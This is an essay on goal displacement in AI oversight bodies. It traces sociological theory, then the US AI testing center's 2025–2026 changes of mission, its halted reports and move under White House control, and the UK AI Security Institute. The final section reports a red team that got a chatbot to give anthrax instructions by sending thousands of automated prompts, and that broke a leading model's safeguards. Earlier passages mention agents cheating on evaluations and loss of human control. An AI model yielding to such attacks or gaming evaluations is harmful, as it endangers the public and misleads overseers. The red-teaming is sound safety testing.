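# Goal displacement in AI safety institutes, evaluators and third-party auditors

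## What goal displacement is and which bodies oversee AI

In the sociology of organizations, goal displacement happens when an organization comes to treat a means as its end, without anyone openly deciding that it should. The means may be a rule, a score or the organization's own survival. A short reference entry, *goals-displacement*, adds that the new goals frequently serve the interests of employees. It credits Robert Michels, who studied German socialists before the First World War, with first noting the pattern. Sociologists have since described it in government bureaus, trade unions, charities and companies.

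Goal displacement may also affect the bodies that oversee artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes that test AI models, independent evaluators have emerged, and legislators have begun to require outside auditors. The stated purpose of all these bodies is to reduce the risk that AI systems harm people. They pursue this purpose through test scores, reports, signed opinions and agreements with companies, which are much easier to observe than a reduction in risk. Whether these means have begun to replace the purpose is an empirical question, and answering it requires a definition of goal displacement narrow enough to exclude some bodies.

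### The classic accounts

Michels took his material from the Social Democratic Party of Germany, which Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes as the world's first socialist party with a million members. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907. He wanted to explain how a small group of officials had come to control a party devoted to equality.

In *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels explains how members lose control of their officials. Ten thousand members cannot meet and deliberate, so they send delegates. As the delegates' work grows more complicated, it requires oratory and specialist knowledge, so unions that once picked delegates by lot or in rotation start to select and train them. Trained delegates become salaried officials, and the members, who now see only summary reports, can no longer check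 what the officials do. For some members the movement had become a career, and Michels supports his account with figures from the party's school in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 went straight from the course into party or union posts, and 40 had to return to manual labor. He remarks that those who missed out tended to resent the party.

Rule by a few officials becomes goal displacement when the officials protect the organization at the expense of its goals. Michels reports that because organization was the only means of reaching socialism, even the party's radical wing held it to "comprise within itself the revolutionary content of the party". If democracy and organization conflicted, democracy would have to give way. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, describes what followed on Michels's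 account. Leaders who need a strong organization to carry out a radical program start to shield it from conservative attack, and they trade the radical aims for moderate ones to do so. Each step looks prudent at the time, and the aims change without anyone proposing to give up socialism.

This is a tendency that an organization's structure can strengthen or weaken, rather than the "iron law" Michels called it. As a counterexample, Blau and colleagues cite a 1956 study by Seymour Martin Lipset and others of the International Typographical Union, a printers' union with two competing internal parties. Clubs and strong local branches trained rival leaders and gave the opposition a base, and no permanent ruling group formed. Michels conceded that labor movements produce people who never tire of asking "Why?", and that better-educated members control their leaders better.

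In 1940 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made "displacement of goals" the central idea of an essay on bureaucracy. He was answering Max Weber, who had held that a hierarchy of trained officials under impersonal rules could reach the highest degree of efficiency. Merton pointed to a problem that Weber had neglected. Officials must follow rules strictly to treat like cases alike, but this discipline also attaches them to the rules themselves. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", meaning that people come to value for its own sake something they first valued for its results. Officials then apply a rule even to cases its drafters never imagined. Merton had already sketched the extreme form in 1938, in *Social Structure and Anomie*, which describes groups whose members forget the original purposes and keep up the prescribed conduct almost obsessively.

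The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, described a loop that Merton had left implicit, and credited James March and Herbert Simon with seeing it first. Rigid officials adjust badly to their task and fall into conflict with the public. The conflict seems to call for more control and regulation, which produce more rigidity. Crozier then asked two questions that he called naive and that Merton had not discussed: why people stick to rules that do not bring the desired results, and why the organization does not get steadily worse if each failure brings more rules. His own approach started from the personal strategies that members pursue, and he drew on a factory study by Alvin Gouldner in which both supervisors and workers used the rules as bargaining tools. An investigator should therefore find out who benefits from a displaced goal, because such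 a goal usually lasts because it suits somebody.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) shifted attention from the inside of the organization to its surroundings. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a New Deal federal agency that provided flood control, fertilizer and public electric power in a region where it had powerful local opponents. It kept going by giving outside interests, including opponents, a share in making its policy, which Selznick called co-optation. But Charles Perrow, in his part of the survey by Blau and colleagues, writes that the TVA had to channel help and resources to relatively well-to-do farmers and away from needy ones to hold support for public power.

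Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik generalized the point in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their term, resource dependence, covers an organization's need for something that others control, such as money, access, staff or legal authority, and the influence this gives them over its conduct. In their account, the influence grows with the importance of the resource, the holder's freedom to grant or withhold it, and the lack of another supplier. A body is therefore in the weakest position when it cannot do without something that only one company can supply and that company is free to withhold it. The theory predicts pressure, but whether the holder has used it and whether the dependent body has yielded each require separate evidence.

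### A worked example: Blau's employment agency

The clearest example of goal displacement is a public employment agency studied in Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). The agency existed to find jobs for unemployed people, but its managers judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held. V. F. Ridgway discussed the case in a 1956 article on performance measurement. According to Martin's summary of that article, the interviewers held quick interviews and very few applicants got jobs.

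To place an applicant, an interviewer has to find out what the person can do, look for a suitable vacancy, telephone employers, and persuade one of them to see the applicant. Only the conversation with the applicant added to the interviewer's count, and a short conversation added as much as a long one. An interviewer who spent an hour telephoning employers therefore missed the chance to add several interviews to the count. Austin (1996) points out in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* that if nobody contacts employers, the interviews can produce nothing of value, however earnestly the staff conduct them. The interviewers need not have been lazy or dishonest to do more of what their managers counted and less of the other work needed to find people jobs.

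Counting more things did not simply solve the problem. Blau found that once the agency's records also covered placements, some interviewers hid vacancy notices from their colleagues so they could fill the jobs themselves. Ridgway's article describes similar cases. Investigators in a law enforcement agency with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick and easy ones near the end of the month and left more urgent ones waiting. In the US Air Force, a composite score combining several measures led to tension between crews and lower morale.

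Blau was less pessimistic than these stories suggest. In the encyclopedia survey, he wrote that statistical evaluation can produce anxiety and competition that interfere with the work, but that staff also tend to develop unofficial habits, such as consulting one another, which restore efficiency. Displacement can be partial, and staff sometimes correct it without being told to.

Goal displacement also occurs in modern companies. The University of Kansas article *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017) describes a company in which senior managers watched a unit's performance numbers so closely that, in the words of the researcher Niki den Nieuwenboer, "a kind of goal displacement occurred". Middle managers used unethical means to get their subordinates to produce the right numbers, and most subordinates went along, if only for fear of losing their jobs. Den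 Nieuwenboer faults senior managers for not checking that staff were doing the work the numbers stood for. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for treating a measurement as the thing it was meant to measure. Metric fixation, the historian Jerry Muller's term, is the broader habit of relying on numbers in place of judgment. Statisticians and economists have their own explanations of why scores become less informative once they become targets.

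### Why intangible goals are the most exposed

Outsiders can at least count how many people an employment service places in jobs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, once reported that the national Employment Service had placed only 17% of its 18.5 million applicants, and that over half had received no help. Those figures are enough reason for Congress to investigate, although they don't explain the failure, and goal displacement is only one possible cause.

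Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, start from the premise that the final social outcomes of a public agency's work are hard to judge, so evaluators frequently look at outputs, such as criminal cases solved or inspections. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, had already linked goal displacement to intangible goals. Such goals give staff little guidance about what to do and give outsiders little to check, so staff turn to tangible tasks, including the upkeep of the organization itself.

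"Reducing AI risk" is an especially intangible goal, at least where the risk is a rare catastrophe, because success means that an event does not happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year without oversight, and that good oversight halves the chance to 0.5%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% without oversight (0.99^10) and about 95% with it. A decade without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that an overseer has halved the danger rather than achieved nothing.

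Perrow observes, in the survey by Blau and colleagues, that a legislature that funds a welfare organization may be content that it merely exists, as evidence of some effort, as long as nobody complains about the spending or the adequacy of the work. The organization is then free to pursue other goals. The same could easily be true of a government that wants to be seen doing something about AI, or a company that wants to be able to mention an outside evaluation.

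This argument has limits, because many harms from AI are neither rare nor invisible. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, for example, the hiring data can show it. Even for rare disasters, someone can observe intermediate results, such as a developer repairing a flaw or delaying a release after reading a test report. An overseer whose findings regularly change what developers do has shown that its work has an effect, though not that it reduces risk. An overseer that can cite only the number of its reports is in the same position as Blau's interviewers, who were judged by the number of interviews they held.

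### Audit rituals and decoupling

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, and Power argued that it had done so without much proof that it worked. Auditors often examine an organization's systems of control instead of the activity those systems are meant to control. The organization responds by producing documents and procedures that an auditor can check, and everyone gets some comfort from the exercise. Power was interpreting a trend and did not measure how often audits fail, and an audit that is partly ritual may still catch real faults. His argument is relevant here because people can come to accept a completed audit in place of the safety or honesty it was supposed to establish.

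Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell offered more exact terms in a 2012 article on decoupling, the sociologists' word for a gap between things that should connect. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not follow it, as when a company publicly promises to test every model before release and then ships one untested. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule does not serve its purpose. For example, the company runs every test it promised, but the tests reveal little about whether the model is dangerous.

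The two gaps call for different investigations. An inspector with access to the records can find an untested model, but finding a useless test requires understanding the danger and what a good test would detect, and for AI that knowledge is still incomplete. Means–ends decoupling also goes more naturally with goal displacement, because staff who do everything the procedure requires have good reason to believe they are doing their job. But decoupling is only a gap at a given moment, which everyone involved may know about and regret, whereas goal displacement also means that the people inside have come to treat the procedure as the goal.

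### Neighboring problems

Several other things can make an overseer disappoint the people who hoped for most from it, and critics often run them together.

Goal displacement is different from a change of mandate, in which a government openly tells a body to stop working on one problem and start on another. Goal displacement happens without such a decision. People who valued the old work may think a change of mandate is a disaster, and they may be right, but their disagreement is with the government's policy. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a minister can announce a small change of emphasis and leave staff to infer a large one. Dated documents help, because a new statute, charter or published remit marks a change of mandate, while a gradual change in conduct under the same remit does not.

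Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, is one of several causes of goal displacement. The interviewers Blau studied displaced their agency's goal without any pressure from industry, and a testing institute could do the same by becoming too attached to its own benchmark. To prove capture, a critic has to show who gained and through what channel, which is often resource dependence.

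Incompetence is a simpler explanation and should be considered before the others. An understaffed evaluator may have the right purpose but pursue it badly. Incompetence can be told apart from goal displacement by how people react when they learn that a test misses dangerous behavior. People who still hold the original purpose will change the test if they have the means, while people for whom the test has become the purpose will defend it or improve its speed and coverage.

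Finally, goal succession occurs when an organization adopts a new goal after reaching the old one or becoming unable to pursue it. The standard example comes from David Sills's 1957 study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that fought polio and later expanded its work to a variety of diseases. The foundation made this change openly, and few people would call it a betrayal. But Perrow, in the survey by Blau and colleagues, shows that whether the goal changed depends on how it is described. If the goal was research on disease, the foundation's own preservation, or prestigious posts for its executives, then it never changed, and fighting polio had only been a means to it.

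Perrow gives two more examples of how the need to survive affects organizations. The leaders of the Townsend organization, an American movement for older people's interests, accepted a shift from political action to recreation because insisting on ideological purity would have weakened an already dying group. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union refused to make a comparable change after Prohibition collapsed, and its organization declined. Survival is thus a strong motive in organizations, but it doesn't always prevail, and an organization that keeps to its purpose may cease to exist as a result.

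### Do organizations have goals at all?

In 1973, Petro Georgiou raised the most basic objection to the idea of goal displacement. He argued that organizations have no goals of their own, only members with individual interests who contribute in return for something they want. Their exchanges determine what the organization does at any time. On this view, saying that an agency's goal was "displaced" assumes an original agreement that never existed. A research director who wants publications, a minister who wants a summit and a company that wants a good report can all take part in an AI institute without sharing any purpose.

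Perrow had already conceded in the same survey by Blau and colleagues that any goal can be seen as a means to a further goal. He also conceded that researchers have inferred goals from officials' statements, questionnaires, behavior, or an organization's contribution to society, and researchers who choose freely among these kinds of evidence can find displacement wherever they want to.

Despite this objection, an outsider can compare a body's published mandate with its conduct and report the difference without believing that the body has a mind. The mandate matters because public bodies, charities and audit firms obtain money, access and legal authority on the strength of their stated purposes, and other people rely on those statements. Perrow's study of a general hospital made roughly this comparison. The hospital's official goals changed only gradually, but its "operative" goals, which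 he inferred from the policies actually in effect, showed several pronounced changes, including a shift from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile. Founders often write vague mandates so that everyone can sign, which makes displacement harder to show. In such cases, the outsider should report that displacement can't be determined.

Four questions put the comparison into usable form:

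1. What was the body's stated purpose?
2. What does the body now do, and what does it reward?
3. Did anyone with authority openly change the purpose?
4. Would success at the present work lower the risk that the body exists to reduce?

A finding of goal displacement requires a gap between the first two answers and a "no" to both the question about open change and the question about risk. Blau's agency meets these conditions if unemployment is substituted for risk. Its purpose was to put people in jobs, but it rewarded interviews, nobody had announced a new purpose, and more interviews did not mean more jobs. The polio foundation does not meet them, because it changed its purpose openly. The TVA is a harder case because its aid went to the wrong farmers by the standard of need, but the bargain protected its power program, which was also part of its purpose. The agency arguably sacrificed one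 stated goal to another, and whether that counts as displacement depends on how central one thinks helping needy farmers was to its original mandate.

Each question needs different evidence. Statutes, charters and announcements establish what the purpose was and whether anyone changed it. Budgets, promotion criteria and published work show what a body does and rewards. Whether success would lower risk is a technical judgment, and AI experts may disagree or not know. If the answer is unknown, that is a reason for more research, but it does not prove goal displacement.

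### The three kinds of AI overseer

Government institutes test AI models and advise ministers and officials. The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's AI testing center are the best-known examples. They depend on politicians for their budgets, legal powers and continued existence. They also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models where no law requires the companies to provide it. They compete for technical staff with the companies whose models they test, and those companies can pay far more.

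Independent evaluators do similar work outside government. An evaluator here means a body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior and reports what it finds. One example is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do. Government institutes also carry out evaluations, but independent evaluators differ in whom they answer to. Their money comes from donors, grants or clients. Their most important resource is access to models, especially for pre-deployment evaluation, which is the testing of a model before its public release. Only the company that built the model can grant this access, usually on terms that also cover how long the testers have and what they may publish. This is severe dependence by Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, because the resource is essential, the company can refuse it, and no one else can supply it.

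Third-party auditors check a company's claims or practices against a standard and give an opinion. The standard may come from a law, a professional body or the company's own published policy, and an auditor can do this work without testing a model. Auditors depend mostly on fees, but also on legislators or customers to create demand for audits and on their reputation to make their opinions valuable. Under the common auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors know that a company that dislikes an opinion can look for a more lenient or cheaper auditor, a practice known as auditor shopping.

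## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The US government's main AI testing body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. It has always been a small office that tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, and it cannot order those companies to do anything.

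According to the EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with a $10 million budget and a consortium of more than 280 members, including the major AI companies. In August 2024 it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

### The new mission of 2025

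Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's first change of name on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented it as a reform under the president's direction and stressed what AI could do for the economy and national security.

The old institute had dealt with AI risk in general. According to the trade publication Nextgov, cited in PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*, it tried to understand and define the risks inherent in AI systems and gave guidance on mitigating them. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also mentions risks to American consumers and the labor market, apparently as part of the older remit.

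The mission statement now on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not contain the word "safety". The center's first listed role is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI systems. Its staff are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and help write security guidelines and voluntary standards. They are also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

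Testing, the voluntary agreements and the work on guidelines therefore continued after the change. A shorter list of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" replaced the general study of risk. A danger that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as the loss of human control over a future system, fits that wording badly, although "such as" leaves some room. The mission covers covert, malicious behavior by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' systems. In practice the staff have interpreted their job more broadly, since the center's research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

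The commercial work was new in 2025. An office that both tests American models and protects their makers from foreign rules has two jobs that can conflict, as agencies in older industries have found. Still, some people who cared about the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's statement for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That described the testing fairly but left out the change in whom the center was supposed to serve.

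The 2026 renaming changed much less. The current mission ends with almost the same words as a copy of the 2025 version on the website Texas Border Business, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the name of a particular NIST laboratory. The new name probably follows from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA page since updated, cites that order as the reason for NASA's own change of vocabulary.

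### Money, directors and influence

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It started with the same amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

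The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 it gained and lost a director, Collin Burns, within days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the administration over military use of its models. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. The department may simply have changed its mind, but if the White House vetoed a technical expert because of a former employer, the next director has reason to avoid displeasing the White House.

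Chris Fall, whom the department chose instead, resigned on July 20 after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent director in early November.

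The center's test results have had little influence on decisions, at least in the one case that outsiders can follow in some detail. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took them offline. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model only days earlier and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including cabinet members, White House staff and several business leaders. The test results seem to have played little part in it.

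Transformer adds that the reports Anthropic and OpenAI issued with their new models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is weaker evidence, because companies choose what to put in such reports and the center may have shared its findings only with the government.

### The voluntary testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new arrangement for testing models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's wider aims as protecting federal systems from attacks that use AI and working with companies on AI security.

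The order gives most of the work to agencies other than the center. According to Republican senator Ted Budd's summary in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The NSA director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers.

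Companies had some success in shaping these terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The president's lawyers also wrote into the order that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. But the word "voluntary" needs some qualification, because later that month the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic showed that the government could stop a model without any licensing law.

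The center's role is unclear. Its mission covers unclassified evaluations, but the cyber benchmark is classified. Unlike the May draft, the signed order includes the Commerce Secretary among the officials to be consulted, so the center can at least contribute through its parent department. In July, Transformer relayed reports that the center would play a "crucial" role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as having a role in the framework but did not specify what that role was.

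Officials could settle the question by publishing the framework, but they have not. They finished it by the August 1 deadline and arranged to brief AI companies on it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People familiar with the plans expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. Semafor also noted that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not read.

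CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still unavailable on September 10. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how much the industry had influenced the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless told the group in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the tests measure, or what happens when a model does badly.

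### The halt in publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. They gave it because of growing concern that people could use advanced models, such as Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

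A detailed report on how a model finds and exploits software flaws could help an attacker, and the government has ordinary reasons to keep such details secret. But it could have withheld them and still published the main results, and it has not publicly explained why it stopped the reports instead.

The pause did not stop every assessment. The center completed one of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on July 8 and published the findings on its website (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Later that month the center and the British institute released a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST also lists new guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Both July assessments concern Chinese models, so the pause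 may apply mainly to American ones. The administration has not published the terms of the pause.

Members of both parties objected. In a June 26 letter, Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help American researchers and companies. Budd also praised the center's public work on security weaknesses in Chinese models.

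In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a longer list of questions. Khanna asked for the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the block on assessment reports, and the removal from the department's website of details about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department took the details down in May without explanation.

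Khanna also said that the center's work directly conflicted with the administration's own policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the center to study Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. According to press reports that Khanna cited, the center had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. If the reports are correct, this is policy–practice decoupling, although officials could defend the omission by citing the words "as appropriate".

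### Closer to the White House

The center's reporting line changed in 2026 without a public announcement. Reuters, citing an October 12 report by The Information, said Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months earlier. They were Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. That would date the arrangement to about April, when Burns arrived and left. It would also explain why Budd addressed the June letter to the two officials and only copied Lutnick.

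The same report described a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement depends heavily on the people in it, and Cairncross left the government on November 19, within weeks of this one becoming public. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether he left amicably.

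A White House official defended the plan to The Information, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where officials made decisions about AI. Others told the Associated Press that being near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. The center's main weakness in the Mythos affair was that its results had little influence, and having the president's attention might have changed that.

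The evidence so far gives this defense little support. If the reported dates are right, Cairncross and Kratsios were already co-managing the center in June, when the government made its decision on Mythos without paying much attention to the center's tests. The center's budget was still $10 million in November. But half a year is a short trial, and larger budgets take longer to arrange.

Critics worry that politics will influence decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, ABC News reported, and that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The reporting presents altered findings as a future risk, but officials have already muted findings, whatever their motive, by stopping reports that the center would otherwise have published. One of those officials was also the center's co-manager.

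It is harder to say whether industry benefits. Companies that lobby the White House would find the center's leaders working nearby, and business leaders were among those who tried to influence the Mythos decision. But OpenAI publicly called for a stronger center shortly before the publishing halt, and Anthropic, which along with OpenAI had the longest testing relationship with the center, was the main target of the government's controls. Because the administration treated AI companies so differently that year, capture by the industry as a whole is a poor explanation.

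### Has the center's goal been displaced?

In June 2025, a cabinet secretary announced a new mandate for the center, gave reasons for the change, and published a new list of duties. The staff's superiors gave them a new purpose, so this was not a case of staff drifting away from their original one.

For 2026, the four questions have to be answered in terms of the center's newer mission. Its stated purpose was to test models for national-security risks, work with industry on voluntary standards, and watch foreign competitors. The center's current work is fairly close to this, since it tests models, assesses Chinese systems and drafts guidance. Outsiders don't know what the center rewards, because they can't see how its managers judge staff or which results bring praise.

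Officials changed the center's purpose only partly in the open. Trump publicly signed the June order that assigned cyber benchmarking to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but the pause in publishing, the co-management and the informal reporting line became known through the press. People in authority made these changes deliberately, unlike the slow drift that Michels and Merton described, but they did not announce or defend them as a new mandate.

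The center could still lower risk by doing its current work well. A test that reveals a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is useful if somebody then restricts access or improves the safeguards. The center's commercial duties could lower or raise risk, because the effect of American dominance of technical standards depends on what the standards require.

The evidence therefore does not establish goal displacement. It better supports the criticism that the center has lost independence and that the public can no longer see its results. These conditions could lead to displacement. If staff keep testing while officials ignore the results and nobody outside can read them, completing tests may become the only way to succeed, much as completing interviews did in Blau's employment agency. Evidence that a developer or an agency had changed a decision because of the center's findings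 would count strongly against displacement, and some may exist in classified or confidential files.

### Proposals for a legal basis

No statute sets out the center's responsibilities, so a commerce secretary could rewrite its mission in 2025, and officials could rearrange its management a year later without asking Congress. In July 2026, Transformer described two legislative proposals that would change this.

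The AI Security and Innovation Act is the more modest of the two. The House Science Committee debated and amended it in the last week of June. It would write the center's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected it to let the center do roughly what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better".

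The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of July, the sponsors had not introduced the bill. It had lost most of its Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws, and they were trying to pass parts of it separately.

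Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their supporters would have to introduce them again. Even if one became law, it would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

Other ideas are at an earlier stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded center with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. Transformer reports that some members of the House have discussed moving the existing center to the Department of Energy, War or State because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience in national security. All three departments answer to the president, so a move would do little to prevent the kind of White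 House control that began in 2026.

A statutory mission would make the center harder to abolish or redirect. It would not by itself have prevented the halt in publishing, because an office can carry out every evaluation the law requires and keep the results secret. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the center to publish its results, presumably with an exception for details that could help an attacker. Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no such requirement. In the letter, Budd asked for publication but left the decision to the White House, and one of the two addressees, Cairncross, had helped order the halt.

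## The UK AI Security Institute after its change of name

Britain dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025, four months before the United States did the same. The institute continues to test models for much the same dangers. It still has no legal powers, however, and in September 2026 it lost access to new American models because the White House asked companies to withhold them.

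Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier in 2023 and learned that the pace of progress surprised even them. Labour came to power in 2024, so the ministers who changed the institute's name had inherited it from a Conservative government.

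### What the announcement changed

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributes the change to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also expanded the institute's work. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

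The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its announcement did not mention the loss of human control over AI systems.

Kyle's reasons were partly economic. He argued that protecting citizens would raise public confidence in AI, so more people would use it and the economy would grow. In the Munich speech he promised to "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", but added that growth depended on dealing with AI's risks. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made the same point to Parliament. On the day of the speech the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science.

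Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. If they were right, excluding bias removed little of the institute's actual work.

### Did the work change?

The institute kept working on loss of control. This is the best test of Kyle's promise, because a body that dealt only with crime and weapons could easily have dropped the subject. In October 2025 the minister Liz Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's research subjects. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the institute's research when an MP asked how the government was preparing for a loss of control.

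On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter. Its main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute called this highly uncertain. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

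The institute also continued its work on safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, members of the institute's red team, who simulate attacks, were trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

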